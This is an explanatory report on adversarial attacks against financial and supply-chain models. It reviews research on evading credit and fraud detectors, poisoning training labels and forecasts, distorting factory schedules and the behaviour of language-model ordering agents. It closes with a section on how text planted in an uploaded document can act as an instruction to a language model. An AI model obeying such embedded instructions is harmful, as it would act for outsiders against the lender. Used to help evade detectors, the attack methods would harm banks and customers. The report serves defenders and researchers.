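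The 8.45% measures what a very well-placed attacker might do. The search needed the model's exact probability for every candidate, and it tried thousands of candidates per request even in the quickest cases. The 4,000 runs took about 24 days on the bank's own server. A customer sees only whether a payment went through, and the bank would probably notice thousands of attempts.

A record can follow the written rules and still not be believable. The search raised the amounts to the system's maximum, which the study gives as 100 million currency units. A simple limit based on the customer's usual payments would stop an overdraft of that size, whatever the model recommended.

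The study also assumes that refusal is still the right decision after the mutable fields change. The 8.45% may therefore include real faults in the model, false inputs and genuine improvements, and outsiders cannot separate them because the fields are confidential.

To repair the model, the researchers retrained it on 4,000 of the altered records, labelled as requests to refuse. They then repeated the search from 4,000 requests not used in the retraining, and it found no valid record that the model would approve. This is good evidence that the retrained model resists that particular search, but the study did not include the harder test of an attacker designing a new search against it. The retrained model was still on trial, running alongside the original. The team suggested treating a request as a likely manipulation if the original model approved it and the retrained model refused it.

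The 2020 result is now mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration on a bank's own system. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to a general framework that handles both linear and non-linear rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, later introduced a method for attacking the deep neural networks that some firms use on data in tables.

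### Why many published attacks describe impossible applicants

Attacks that ignore the rules remain common in research. In an invented example, a 41-year-old tenant is refused a 24-month loan. An image-style attack alters the application until the model accepts it, with a term of 22.7 months, an age of 38.4 and a housing status of 0.7 tenant and 0.3 owner. The change is small by the attack's own measure of distance, but the lender's form accepts only whole months, nobody can become younger, and the system takes age from an identity document. The housing status is split because models usually store a category as a set of columns containing 0 or 1, and an attack that treats these as ordinary numbers can leave fractions in several at once.

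*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) measured how conspicuous such records are. It tested five attacks from image research against four types of model on 11 public datasets. One measure was the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how fields vary together. For instance, an income of €9,000 and a rent of €300 may each be common, but the combination is rare, so a record with both gets a large distance. A record counted as an outlier if its distance exceeded a statistical threshold.

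Three of the attacks, including PGD, spread changes across many fields. On Adult, a dataset of personal details from the US census, nearly all of their altered records were outliers, whichever model they attacked. On COMPAS, which contains criminal-justice records, all of them were. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's decision, produced far fewer outliers (20–46% on Adult and 22–51% on COMPAS) and still fooled the models often. A lender therefore cannot assume that manipulated records will always be outliers.

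The measure is also only a rough guide to whether someone could submit a record, because an impossible record can fall in the middle of the data and a real applicant with unusual circumstances can be an outlier. He et al. left dependencies between fields to future work, and none of their datasets contains loan applications. We can't infer much about a lender's exposure from an attack's high success rate on tabular data without knowing how many of the altered records are feasible.

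### Which threat is more likely

Based on the evidence, ordinary misstatement is a likelier threat to a credit system than evasion. It needs no technical skill, it works against every model that gives weight to the falsified field, and Berg and colleagues found strong signs of it in real loans that later defaulted more often. The evidence for evasion comes from researchers with privileged access who ran searches on stored records. Ghamizi and colleagues mention that a check of the bank's historical data gave "remarkable results" for the previous year, but they do not say what it found.

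In practice, the two threats overlap. The officer who tried debts of €10,000, then €19,000, then €10,000 again was both entering false figures and using the bank's own model to find out which false figure would pass. She didn't need to know the model's weights, because the system returned a result within seconds of every attempt. Some online lenders give applicants a similar tool by offering instant quotes without limiting revised applications. The man with 30 SIM cards managed without such a tool by studying a digital lender's approvals. Lenders can defend against this by restricting repeated scoring and by checking the facts, and they can start on either without research into adversarial examples.

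The ranking of the two threats is fairly secure, but their size is uncertain. The best field evidence comes from one bank during a financial crisis more than 15 years ago and concerns employees, whose opportunities differ from those of applicants. Evasion is also harder to observe. If every field in a record is true and the model is wrong, a later default looks like bad luck, so the shortage of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Neither study covers lenders that use language models to read applications, and the balance may differ there.

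A lender can get a better estimate from its own records if it stores every scoring attempt. It can then compare defaults between loans that barely passed on the first attempt and loans that barely passed after several. The European bank already had the data for this comparison in a database that its risk managers rarely used.

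## Trace how fraudsters shape what a fraud detector sees and learns

A refused borrower may apply again two or three times, but someone with a batch of stolen cards can attempt hundreds of payments and learn from every approval and refusal. The bank, in turn, retrains its detector on recent payments, so a pattern that worked in March may fail in April. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that most published attacks on machine-learning models target a fixed model, whereas many real systems work on a continuous stream of data.

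An attacker in image research can usually test thousands of pictures before choosing one, but each test a fraudster runs is a payment, and a refusal may get the card blocked. Suppose he has 100 cards and a pattern of payments that the bank accepts 40% of the time. Using all the cards on that pattern gives him 40 successes. If he spends 30 cards on tests that all fail but finds a pattern that works 70% of the time, the other 70 cards give him 49. If the search takes 50 cards, he gets only 35. A bank therefore gains by making him use up more cards on tests and by changing its model before he can exploit what he has found.

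### What the fraudster cannot see

A fraud detector uses the details of a payment and features that the bank calculates from past payments. Suppose a thief spends €90 in an online shop. The payment is 0.9 times the card owner's average if she spends €100 at a time on average, but six times her average if she spends €15. The bank may also calculate what share of the shop's recent payments turned out to be fraudulent, which depends partly on other thieves. The thief chooses the amount and the shop, but he would need the histories of both the card and the shop to know the values of these features.

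A fraudster can influence some of a detector's features, such as counts of recent payments, but cannot set them directly. An attack that edits these features may therefore produce a record that no sequence of real payments could create, such as a card with three payments in the last hour and none in the last day.

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) assume a very well-informed attacker. He has put malware on the victims' devices or stolen their logins, so he can see a month of their bank transfers and make new ones in their name. He also trains his own imitation of the detector on an old dataset of bank transfers. He tries different amounts and times on the imitation and submits only the transfers it accepts.

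The researchers used two datasets of real transfers from one banking group and added artificial frauds. The detectors flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers, about as many as a bank's staff could inspect. When the attacker knew nothing about the detector itself, a random forest accepted 60–63% of the frauds he submitted and a logistic regression accepted 98–100%. Knowing which features the bank calculated helped him little, but with complete knowledge he got every submitted fraud through. The study's summary gives a range of 60% to 100%, but its detailed results go as low as 45% for a detector that combined a random forest with anomaly detection.

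These rates are for single transfers, but the fraudster wanted several from each victim. The forest detected 93% of the attacks at some point when he aimed for 20 transfers of €2,500, and 68% when he aimed for five of €15,000. Carminati and colleagues consider the attack hard to carry out in practice, mainly because banks rarely release the data needed to train the imitation.

### An attacker that learns from refusals

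Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, assume much less. Their attacker has stolen or cloned cards but no access to the owners' devices or past payments. He knows in general how fraud detectors work, but not the weights of this one. The study divides each payment into three parts:

x = (x_c, x_k, x_u)

Here x_c contains what the attacker controls, such as the payment amount; x_k contains what he knows but cannot change, such as the card's brand; and x_u contains what is hidden from him, including the card's history. After each payment he learns only whether the bank accepted it. An ordinary card thief is in a similar position.

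Lunghi and colleagues also drop a common requirement in attack research, that a person should not notice the manipulation. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, for instance, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) tried to keep altered transactions similar to normal ones. Lunghi and colleagues argue that this restricts the attacker needlessly, because analysts look only at payments the detector flags. A payment can look absurd to a person and still go through if its score is low. They are right about approval, but the cardholder may still notice the payment on her statement, and if she complains, that affects what the bank learns from it.

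The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program sees x_k, picks values for x_c at random from a range, and receives a reward of 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if it refuses. It then shifts the range towards values that have worked. Its goal is to maximise total successes over a limited number of attempts:

Σ (1 − f(x_c, x_k, x_u))

where f is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Early failures count against the total, so the program has a reason to learn quickly.

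The researchers tested it against a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule that refused payments with extreme values. For comparison, they used simpler attacks that imitate genuine payments. These simpler attacks had an advantage because they started with data from at least 1,000 past transactions. One dataset came from a simulator of cardholders and shops, another contained real European card payments from 2013, and a third consisted of abstract clusters of points. The table gives the share of frauds accepted, counted from the first attempt.

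| Data and detector | Outside the attacker's control | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, forest | Nothing | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, forest | Card and shop histories | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | Nothing | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, neural network | Card and shop histories | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
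| Real, forest | Three quarters of features | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, neural network | Three quarters of features | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful to a bank, because in them the attacker controls only what a thief plausibly could. With the histories hidden, the attack defeated the neural network but achieved little against the forest. The forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, and after 4,000 attempts the attacker had raised this only to 28%. He would have had about 228 refusals in his first 300 attempts, and might have lost a card with each one.

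The two rows for real payments are harder to interpret. To protect customers, the dataset's publishers replaced most of the original fields with anonymous mathematical combinations of them. The researchers therefore chose at random which features the attacker could control, and nobody knows whether a thief could set those features.

Other simplifications helped the attacker. The detector answered immediately and did not change during the 4,000 attempts, so the experiment tests only how the fraudster adapts. Half the payments in the data were fraudulent, which affects how strict a detector becomes. The forest's published precision and recall on the simulated data imply that it flagged about 4% of honest payments. A bank that could not inconvenience that many customers would need a more lenient cut-off, which would let more fraud through. Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA is not ready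 for use against a real system, partly because it does not handle categories or limits on how often a card can be used.

### Attacks that transfer from one model to another

A fraudster who cannot see the bank's model can build his own and hope that the same payments fool both. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested this on the same 284,807 real card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. They first attacked a logistic regression, with full access to its weights. Their method shifts each input by the same amount, up or down, whichever lowers the fraud score. The model's recall fell from 92% to 56%. Of 36 altered frauds tried on a random forest, 34 (94%) fooled it too.

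Thirty-six cases is a small sample, and the two models had learned from the same data, which a real fraudster would first have to obtain. The changes were also unrealistic, because the attack moved each of the 28 anonymous features by 2.2, in one case from −0.15 to −2.35, and fraudsters cannot change these features directly. They can choose the amount and the time, but these hardly changed in the published example. The forest in the FRAUD-RLA simulation probably resisted much better because the attacker could not alter the card and shop histories.

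The result for the logistic regression may understate what an attacker with full access could do. Moving further in the right direction always lowers a logistic regression's score, so large enough changes should get every fraud past the model, but larger changes did not push recall below 56%. One possible cause is rounding. When the model is almost certain that a payment is fraudulent, the calculated effect of each input can round to zero, and the method then leaves the payment unchanged.

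In all three studies, the forest did at least as well on ordinary fraud as the neural network or logistic regression it was compared with, but its resistance to attack varied greatly with what the attacker could change. A security team should therefore check which features the attacker controlled before comparing success rates.

### How missed fraud enters the training data

If a bank approves a fraudulent payment and nobody reports it, the bank loses money and stores the payment as legitimate. The fraudster has then poisoned the bank's training data without needing access to its database.

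In an invented example, a bank approves payments that score below 0.1 and sends riskier ones to an analyst. Last month it approved 1,000 small purchases of gift cards from new devices, and 120 of them were fraudulent. The bank retrains its detector on that month's data, and the detector scores each kind of payment by the share labelled as fraud:

score = frauds reported / all payments of this kind

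If the cardholders report all 120 frauds, the score is 0.12 and similar payments will go to an analyst. If they overlook 40 of them, the score is 80/1,000 = 0.08 and the bank will approve such payments automatically, although the true risk is still 12%.

Suppose the thieves then double their frauds to 240, alongside the same 880 honest purchases. What happens at the next retraining depends on the cardholders:

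| Share of frauds reported | Frauds reported | New score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 160 of 240 | 160/1,120 = 0.14 | Send to analyst |
| One third | 80 of 240 | 80/1,120 = 0.07 | Approve |

Fraud reports can correct the model, but only if enough cardholders notice the fraud. A complaint may arrive weeks after the payment, so a bank that retrains every week without waiting for complaints will temporarily count many recent frauds as legitimate. The bank can look for unreported frauds by investigating a random sample of approved payments.

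An accepted fraud can also help the next one succeed before the detector is retrained. Many detectors check whether the customer has paid the same recipient before. After one fraudulent transfer goes through, the recipient counts as known, so the detector scores a second transfer to them as less risky.

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated two months of such attacks on six detectors, using real transfers from an Italian bank and mostly artificial frauds. As in the earlier study of bank transfers, the attacker could watch his victims' accounts and test his frauds on an imitation of the detector. He could not choose the labels. If the detector accepted a fraud, the bank recorded it as legitimate and used it for retraining, and the attacker then tried larger or more frequent transfers. If the detector caught a fraud, the bank protected that victim from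 then on.

Each simulated attack had 30 victims. With partial or no knowledge of the detector, the attacker stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the detector and on how greedy he was. The detectors eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the victims, often after the first losses. An attacker with no knowledge of the detector stole at most about €65,000 when the bank used a random forest, but up to €349,876 when it used a support vector machine (another kind of classifier). An attacker with complete knowledge was never caught and stole up to €1,029,231.

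It is unclear how much of this was due to poisoning, because none of the study's four experiments includes a detector that is attacked but never retrained, and the attacker's strategy was to raise the amounts as the attack went on. Retraining weekly or every two weeks generally made no substantial difference. The main exception was the neural network facing a fully informed attacker, where weekly retraining nearly doubled the losses in some cases. The experiments show that repeated fraud can continue while a bank retrains, but they do not measure the extra damage from false labels.

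In *AdvBench*, a master's thesis from the same university, Biarese ran similar simulations with other algorithms. Attacks that used a model's gradients (the calculated effects of small changes to its inputs) stole far less than attacks that used only its decisions, unless the attacker had complete knowledge. Biarese attributes this to a less precise imitation of the detector. A bank that tests itself only with gradient methods could underestimate its risk.

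### Attacks that cause false alarms

Some attackers may want the detector to flag honest payments, one reason being to overload the analysts. Suppose the analysts can examine 400 cases a day and normally receive 400 alerts, 60 of them real frauds. If an attacker adds 400 harmless payments that trigger alerts, and the analysts choose cases at random, they will see only about 30 of the frauds. Ranking the alerts by score helps, unless the harmless payments score as high as the frauds.

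An attacker might also want to hurt a shop or its customers. If 20 of a shop's 1,000 monthly payments are fraudulent, a detector that has learned this gives each payment there a score of 0.02. The attacker could make 120 payments there with his own cards and falsely report them as stolen. If the bank believes him, the score rises to 140/1,120 = 0.125 and the shop's honest customers all go to review. Attackers can therefore influence labels when the bank relies on a dishonest cardholder's word, although Paladini and colleagues assume they cannot, because the bank assigns the labels. This plan is riskier than leaving fraud unreported, because the false reports would come from accounts the bank can identify.

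There is little evidence of such attacks on fraud detectors. Carminati and colleagues list denying the system's services to customers and analysts as a possible goal, but do not test it. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes the same danger in malware detection, where poisoned training data can make a detector treat harmless software as malicious.

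The closest measurement concerns insurance claims. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that corrupted labels cut a fraud detector's recall from 88% to 47% and its accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, attributes these drops to flipping just 5% of the labels.

Most of the lost accuracy must have come from honest claims that the model wrongly flagged. The published figures imply that about 8% of the claims were fraudulent, so the extra missed frauds account for only about 3 of the 22.7 percentage points lost. By this calculation, the share of honest claims flagged rose from about 2% to 23%. The study's F1-score for fraud, which combines precision and recall, implies a rise to only about 6%, so the study's figures are not fully consistent, but both estimates show a sharp increase in false alarms.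 The attacker in this experiment could change labels at will, which in practice would require an insider, access to the bank's or insurer's records, or many false reports.

Fraud detectors also produce many false alarms without any such attack. In tests by Paladini and colleagues, only 12–21% of alerts were real frauds, so analysts would have checked between four and eight honest transfers for each fraud they found. When the researchers trained the detectors to resist evasion, false alarms rose by 13–83%, depending on the model. A bank that tightens its detector after an attack therefore needs to check that its analysts can handle the extra alerts.

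## Trace how distorted data changes forecasts, orders and schedules

In stock planning, even a small false figure changes the order, and the harm depends on how much the firm loses by ordering too much or too little.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose a firm orders a product once, before the season starts, and cannot reorder. Demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 units and a standard deviation (a measure of its spread) of 200. Each unit short costs the firm €4 in lost profit, and each unit left over costs €1. (All these numbers are invented.)

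The firm should keep adding units to the order until the chance of needing the next one has fallen to one in five. At that point, a 20% chance of saving €4 just balances an 80% chance of wasting €1. The general rule is

order = mean forecast + z × standard deviation

where z is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability

shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

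In this case the probability is 4/5, so z is about 0.84 and the firm orders 1,168 units.

Now suppose somebody falsifies the sales history so that the mean forecast is 20% too high or too low, while true demand stays the same:

| Mean forecast | Order | Average shortage | Average surplus | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (honest) | 1,168 | 22.3 | 190.7 | €280 |
| 1,200 | 1,368 | 2.6 | 370.9 | €381 |
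| 800 | 968 | 96.6 | 64.9 | €451 |

Even an undistorted forecast costs €280, because demand is uncertain. Inflating the mean by 200 units adds €101, while understating it by the same amount adds €171. For a product that spoils, a shortage might cost €1 per unit and a surplus €4, which would swap the last two costs in the table. To decide which false figures to worry about, a firm should therefore start with what shortages and surpluses cost it.

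If the mean is 5% too high or too low, the expected cost rises by only €8 or €9, but a 20% error adds roughly 12 to 18 times as much. An attacker who makes only small changes to avoid notice therefore can't do much harm to a single order, though the losses add up if the same error affects thousands of products.

The person who supplies a false figure usually doesn't bear the cost of it. For example, when a customer exaggerates her forecast, she has more stock to draw on, and her supplier pays for the surplus.

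### Why customers inflate their orders

Customers have the most reason to exaggerate their orders when goods are scarce. In another hypothetical example, a manufacturer has 120 units to divide between two shops that could each sell 100. It allocates the units in proportion to the shops' orders.

| Shop A orders | Shop B orders | A receives | B receives | Total demand the manufacturer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
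| 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 200 |
| 200 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 300 |
| 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 | 400 |

Shop A doubles its order and gains 20 units that would have gone to B. Once B does the same, each shop gets its original share again, but the manufacturer now receives orders for twice the real demand.

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) proved a general version of this result. In its model, identical retailers place orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If output μ falls short of total orders Q, a retailer who ordered z units receives z × μ/Q. When a shortage is possible, each retailer does best by ordering more than it would under the ordinary stocking rule.

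The risk of a surplus restrains the retailer. If the manufacturer can fill every order after all, the retailer receives more than she wanted, as Lariviere and Cachon point out in *An equilibrium analysis of linear proportional and uniform allocation*. Free returns and easy cancellation remove this risk, and Lee and colleagues warn that orders may then be worse than useless as a guide to demand. They add that retailers also protect themselves against imagined shortages, so a false rumour of scarcity could produce many genuine orders.

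*Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* analysed a real supply chain of one supplier and 73 stores, covering 3,251 products over 1,370 days, and found that stores rushed to build up private stocks when the supplier ran low. The study measured how much more shipments varied than sales, and this stockpiling raised those measures by 6% to 19%. ZLC, a logistics institute in Zaragoza, reports laboratory experiments in which fewer than 10% of orders matched true demand when the supplier divided scarce goods in proportion to orders. Exaggeration seems to be very common when the rules reward it, but in the 73-store chain it explained only a modest part of the extra variation in shipments.

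An inflated order is hard to defend against because it is not forged. The customer placed it and may have to pay for the goods. Confirming that the order is authentic does not help, because the mistake is treating it as a measure of how much the customer can sell.

### How orders come to swing more than sales

Orders can mislead a manufacturer even if every customer is honest. In *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a companion article for MIT Sloan Management Review, Lee and colleagues describe what Procter & Gamble managers found when they examined sales of Pampers nappies. Babies used nappies at a steady rate and shop sales varied only moderately, but distributors' orders varied much more, and the company's own orders for materials varied more still. Procter & Gamble called this growing variability along the chain the bullwhip effect.

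Lee and colleagues start from an ideal case in which the bullwhip effect does not occur. If average demand is stable, supply is unlimited, orders cost nothing to place and prices never change, a retailer reorders what she sold last week, so her orders vary exactly as much as her sales. Each of these conditions can fail. Retailers who see sales rise expect further growth and order extra. They also order more than they need when supply is short, save up orders to spread the cost of a delivery, and stock up when the price is low.

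The first of these causes has a simple formula. Suppose that a share ρ of any unusual rise or fall in sales carries over to the following week, and that deliveries arrive after v weeks. The retailer's best order is

latest sales + [ρ(1 − ρ^(v+1)) / (1 − ρ)] × (latest sales − previous sales)

With ρ = 0.5 and v = 1, the factor in square brackets is 0.75. In the following invented case, sales rise for one week, and a wholesaler applies the same formula to the retailer's orders:

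| Week | Shop sales | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 135 | 161 |
| 3 | 100 | 85 | 48 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 111 |

When shop sales rise by 20 units, orders to the manufacturer rise by 61, then fall the next week to less than half their normal level. Slower deliveries amplify these swings because the retailer must plan for more weeks of higher sales. With slower deliveries (v = 4), the retailer would order 139 units in the second week. A false report of 20 extra sales would cause the same swings, so someone who can change only the shop's figures can disrupt production two steps up the supply chain.

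Swings also make the manufacturer's estimate of the standard deviation too large. In the stocking example, if the firm believed the standard deviation was 400 when it was 200, it would order 1,337 units and its expected cost would rise from €280 to €356, even though its mean forecast was correct.

Researchers disagree about how much of the effect human error causes. In 1989 John Sterman studied it with the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which four players run a supply chain for beer. He blamed players who kept ordering because they disregarded goods already on order. Lee and colleagues accept that this happens but show that sensible players could produce the same pattern. If they are right, training planners to stay calm will not remove the swings, and a manufacturer needs better information about final sales.

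### Duplicate orders and Cisco's write-off

Some customers place the same order with two distributors and, when one delivers, cancel the order with the other. *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (Armony and Plambeck, 2005) analyzes how this affects a manufacturer who doesn't know about it.

Their model has two distributors, each with λ new customers a week. A customer whose distributor has run out will, with probability α, try the other one, and if that has also run out, she orders from both. The manufacturer counts every order as a separate customer, so her estimate of λ is too high by

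λ × α × P

where P is the share of time for which both distributors are out of stock. For example, if each distributor has 100 new customers a week, half of them are willing to order twice, and both distributors are out of stock 40% of the time, the manufacturer estimates 120 customers per distributor.

The manufacturer also misreads the cancellations. When customers cancel their spare orders after receiving their goods, she thinks they gave up waiting. She therefore overestimates both how many customers she has and how impatient they are.

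As production capacity grows, the distributors run out less often and the overestimate of demand shrinks. The expansion therefore removes part of the apparent demand that made it seem necessary during the shortage.

Armony and Plambeck found that duplicate orders can lead a manufacturer to build too little capacity in the short term. Customers who order from both distributors take whichever unit arrives first, which in effect pools the two stocks. A manufacturer who does not know this can misjudge how many sales an extra unit of capacity would save. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the manufacturer invested too little when capacity was expensive and already exceeded the demand rate. If demand stays stable and she keeps re-estimating it and adjusting capacity, she eventually builds too much.

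Armony and Plambeck use the example of Cisco, a network equipment maker that wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory in 2001. They say some resellers placed duplicate orders for its products with distributors in different regions. They conclude that estimation errors caused the write-off and that the economic downturn does not fully explain it.

The mechanism is convincing, but how much it contributed is less certain. The model assumes stable demand, whereas demand for Cisco's products fell sharply in the downturn, so the model alone cannot show how much of the $2.2 billion came from each cause. The customers did not need to intend any harm. They wanted equipment sooner, and the ordering system let them place duplicate orders.

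### Deliberate attacks on demand forecasts

There is much less evidence of deliberate attacks than of inflated orders. The studies of attacks on forecasts and schedules described below are all simulations, which can show how false data would affect a model but not how often anyone attempts such an attack.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld et al., 2016) is an early mathematical treatment of how manipulated data changes forecasts. An autoregressive model forecasts the next value of a series from its latest values. The attacker wants to pull the forecasts towards a chosen target but can make only limited changes to the model's input data.

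An invented model shows why the choice of figure matters:

next week's sales = 10 + 0.6 × this week's sales + 0.3 × last week's sales

If sales have been steady at 100, the forecast is also 100. Overstating last week's sales by 10 raises the forecast to 103, while overstating this week's by 10 raises it to 106. The effect of the second change persists because the model uses each forecast to calculate the next one. The forecasts for the following two weeks are 106.6 and 105.8. Alfeld et al. showed how an attacker who knows the model can calculate the best set of changes, which in their tests worked better than random changes or changes chosen by a simple step-by-step method. They call the attack poisoning, although it changes only the model's inputs and not the model itself.

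Attackers can also corrupt the data used to train a forecasting model. Suppose a retailer's linear regression has a weight for extra umbrella sales on rainy weekends, estimated from ten such weekends with 50 extra sales each. If an attacker changes two of those figures to 150, the estimate rises from 50 to 70. The forecasts for other products hardly change, because this weight does not affect them.

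A manager who checks only overall accuracy is unlikely to notice this kind of targeted attack. If a system forecasts 1,000 products with an average error of 10%, and an attacker raises the error for one product to 30%, the overall average rises to only 10.02%. The retailer needs to check errors product by product, especially for expensive goods and for weights that depend on only a few past records.

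A false forecast matters only if it changes what the firm does. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models (2021)* simulated the effect on orders, using false sales figures that reduced the stock a system recommended for a supermarket. Recommending too little stock does more harm than recommending too much when shortages cost more than surplus, as in the first example above.

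### False price forecasts and factory schedules

Factories that use a lot of electricity can save money by producing more in hours when power is cheap, a practice called demand response. They rely on price forecasts, which depend on outside data about the weather and electricity use. By altering this data, an attacker might disrupt production without access to the factory's own systems.

An invented factory must run for two of the next four hours, in which the prices will be €40, €60, €80 and €100. With a correct forecast, it runs in the first two hours and pays €100. Running at half power throughout would cost €140, so flexibility saves €40. Two false forecasts have very different effects:

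| Forecast | Average error | Hours chosen | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 80, 100 (correct) | €0 | First two | €100 |
| 90, 110, 130, 150 (all €50 too high) | €50 | First two | €100 |
| 100, 80, 60, 40 (order reversed) | €40 | Last two | €180 |

The forecast with the larger error does no damage because the cheapest hours stay the same. The reversed forecast makes flexible production more expensive than steady production.

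Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, tested this with German electricity prices. They trained a neural network on data from 2023 and 2024, keeping November 2024 for testing. The network forecast a day's 24 hourly prices from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. A separate program then chose the cheapest production schedule within the plant's limits on power, storage and daily output.

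One of their attacks changed the inputs so as to make the price forecast as wrong as possible. The other, the mirror attack, tried to turn the price pattern upside down. It pulled the forecast for each hour towards

average price − 3 × (original forecast − average price)

The attacker knew the network's weights. The researchers removed impossible values, such as solar power at night, to make the false inputs harder to spot. They judged that a person might overlook changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation in each input but would notice larger ones fairly easily.

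The first attack produced forecast errors two to three times as large as the mirror attack but did much less financial damage. It tended to move all the day's prices up or down together, as in the second row of the table above. Because the plant had to produce the same total each day, such a shift rarely changed the schedule.

For the mirror attack, Kortmann and Cramer also calculated the losses of four simulated plants in November 2024:

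| Plant | Saving from flexibility, no attack | Extra cost, small attack (0.1) | Extra cost, large attack (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

The small attack cut the plants' savings by 4% to 7%. The large one eliminated most of the savings at three plants and left the aluminium plant worse off than if it had run steadily. As in the stocking example, small errors do little harm, because the schedule changes only when the false prices are wrong enough to make a different set of hours look cheaper.

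These figures could be too high or too low for a real plant. An attacker would rarely know the network's weights, and Kortmann and Cramer expect attacks without that knowledge to be weaker. But the mirror attack is only a rule of thumb, and an attack designed around a particular plant's schedule might do more damage. Under the largest attack, flexible production still saved money in the summer months because solar power gave prices a strong daily pattern, while in winter the savings fell to around zero. The researchers used their own judgement to separate small changes from conspicuous ones, and did not test whether planners would notice them.

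A firm testing its own scheduling system should measure the extra cost of the schedule instead of the forecast error. Otherwise it may focus on attacks that barely change production and miss those that reverse it.

### Language-model agents that place orders

A firm can also let a language model choose the order quantity directly. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues studied this in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), using a version of the Beer Game in which language-model agents replaced the human players. A separate agent ran each link in the chain: retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, each agent chose how much to order from the next link up. Only the retailer saw customer demand, and goods typically took two weeks to arrive. Each link paid for unsold stock and orders it could not fill.

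The researchers ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same instructions and customer demand every time. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of total cost as a percentage of the average.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
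| Qwen-3 4B, trained for this task | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Supply chains run by GPT-5 mini and the untrained Qwen model cost on average 33% and 77% less, respectively, than those run by teams of students who had played the same game. But a firm runs its supply chain only once, and with either GPT-5 mini or Llama its costs could have been more than twice the average without any external cause.

The differences between runs were small at the retailer and grew towards the factory. At each link, they also tended to grow from week to week. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. To separate it from the ordinary kind, they split the variance of an order q into two parts, where D is customer demand:

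Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The first part comes from changes in demand, and the second is what remains when demand is the same in every run. In one test, customers bought exactly four units every week, so the first part was zero, but orders still varied widely further up the chain.

Asking the model for the same order many times and taking the most common answer did not solve the problem, with either 10 answers or 100. Long and colleagues attribute the failure to faults in how the models set orders, such as reacting too strongly to unfilled orders and leaving out goods already on the way. Sterman found much the same mistakes in people.

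Training the Qwen model on simulated supply chains helped when all four links shared one model and pooled what they learned. When each link trained its own model only on its own costs, the chain performed worse than with no training. This is a problem in practice because independent companies rarely share their costs with each other.

A simple spending limit was nearly as effective at reducing instability. It stopped the agents from spending more than twice what total customer demand would require. For the untrained Qwen model, the variation between runs fell from 26% to 12% and the highest cost fell by 45%. The effect on average cost is less clear, because the study reports a reduction of 3% in one place and 22% in another. The limit depends on a demand figure, so an interested party who can inflate that figure can also raise the limit.

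Nobody in Long and colleagues' experiments submitted a false order or sales figure, so the link to manipulation is an inference. If small random differences grow as they pass up the chain, a small false order would probably grow too. Erratic ordering might also hide manipulation, because a supplier who is used to sudden jumps has less reason to question another. The models tested were small or are no longer the newest, and stronger ones may order more steadily.

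A firm could test the inference by adding one false order to half of a set of otherwise identical simulated runs and comparing the factory's orders in the two halves. It would need many runs because costs vary by 26% to 52% even without interference, so a single bad result would not show that the false order had any effect.

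## Check what language models do with forged documents, hidden instructions and false news

The ordering agents in the Beer Game received accurate figures from a simulation. Firms also use language models to read loan applications, invoices and news articles, all written by outsiders.

### How a document can act as an instruction

To assess an application, a lender's software gives the language model one long sequence of text containing the lender's instructions, the application form, the contents of uploaded files and the results of any database searches. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything in the sequence, adds it to the end, and repeats until the answer is complete.

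A language model does not separate instructions from data as strictly as a well-written payment program, which treats whatever a customer types into the name field as a name. Developers train models to follow the operator's instructions and to treat documents only as material to read, but training only makes this behavior likely, and the right wording can overcome it. If a bank statement contains a sentence that resembles an order from the lender's head office, the model may act on it.

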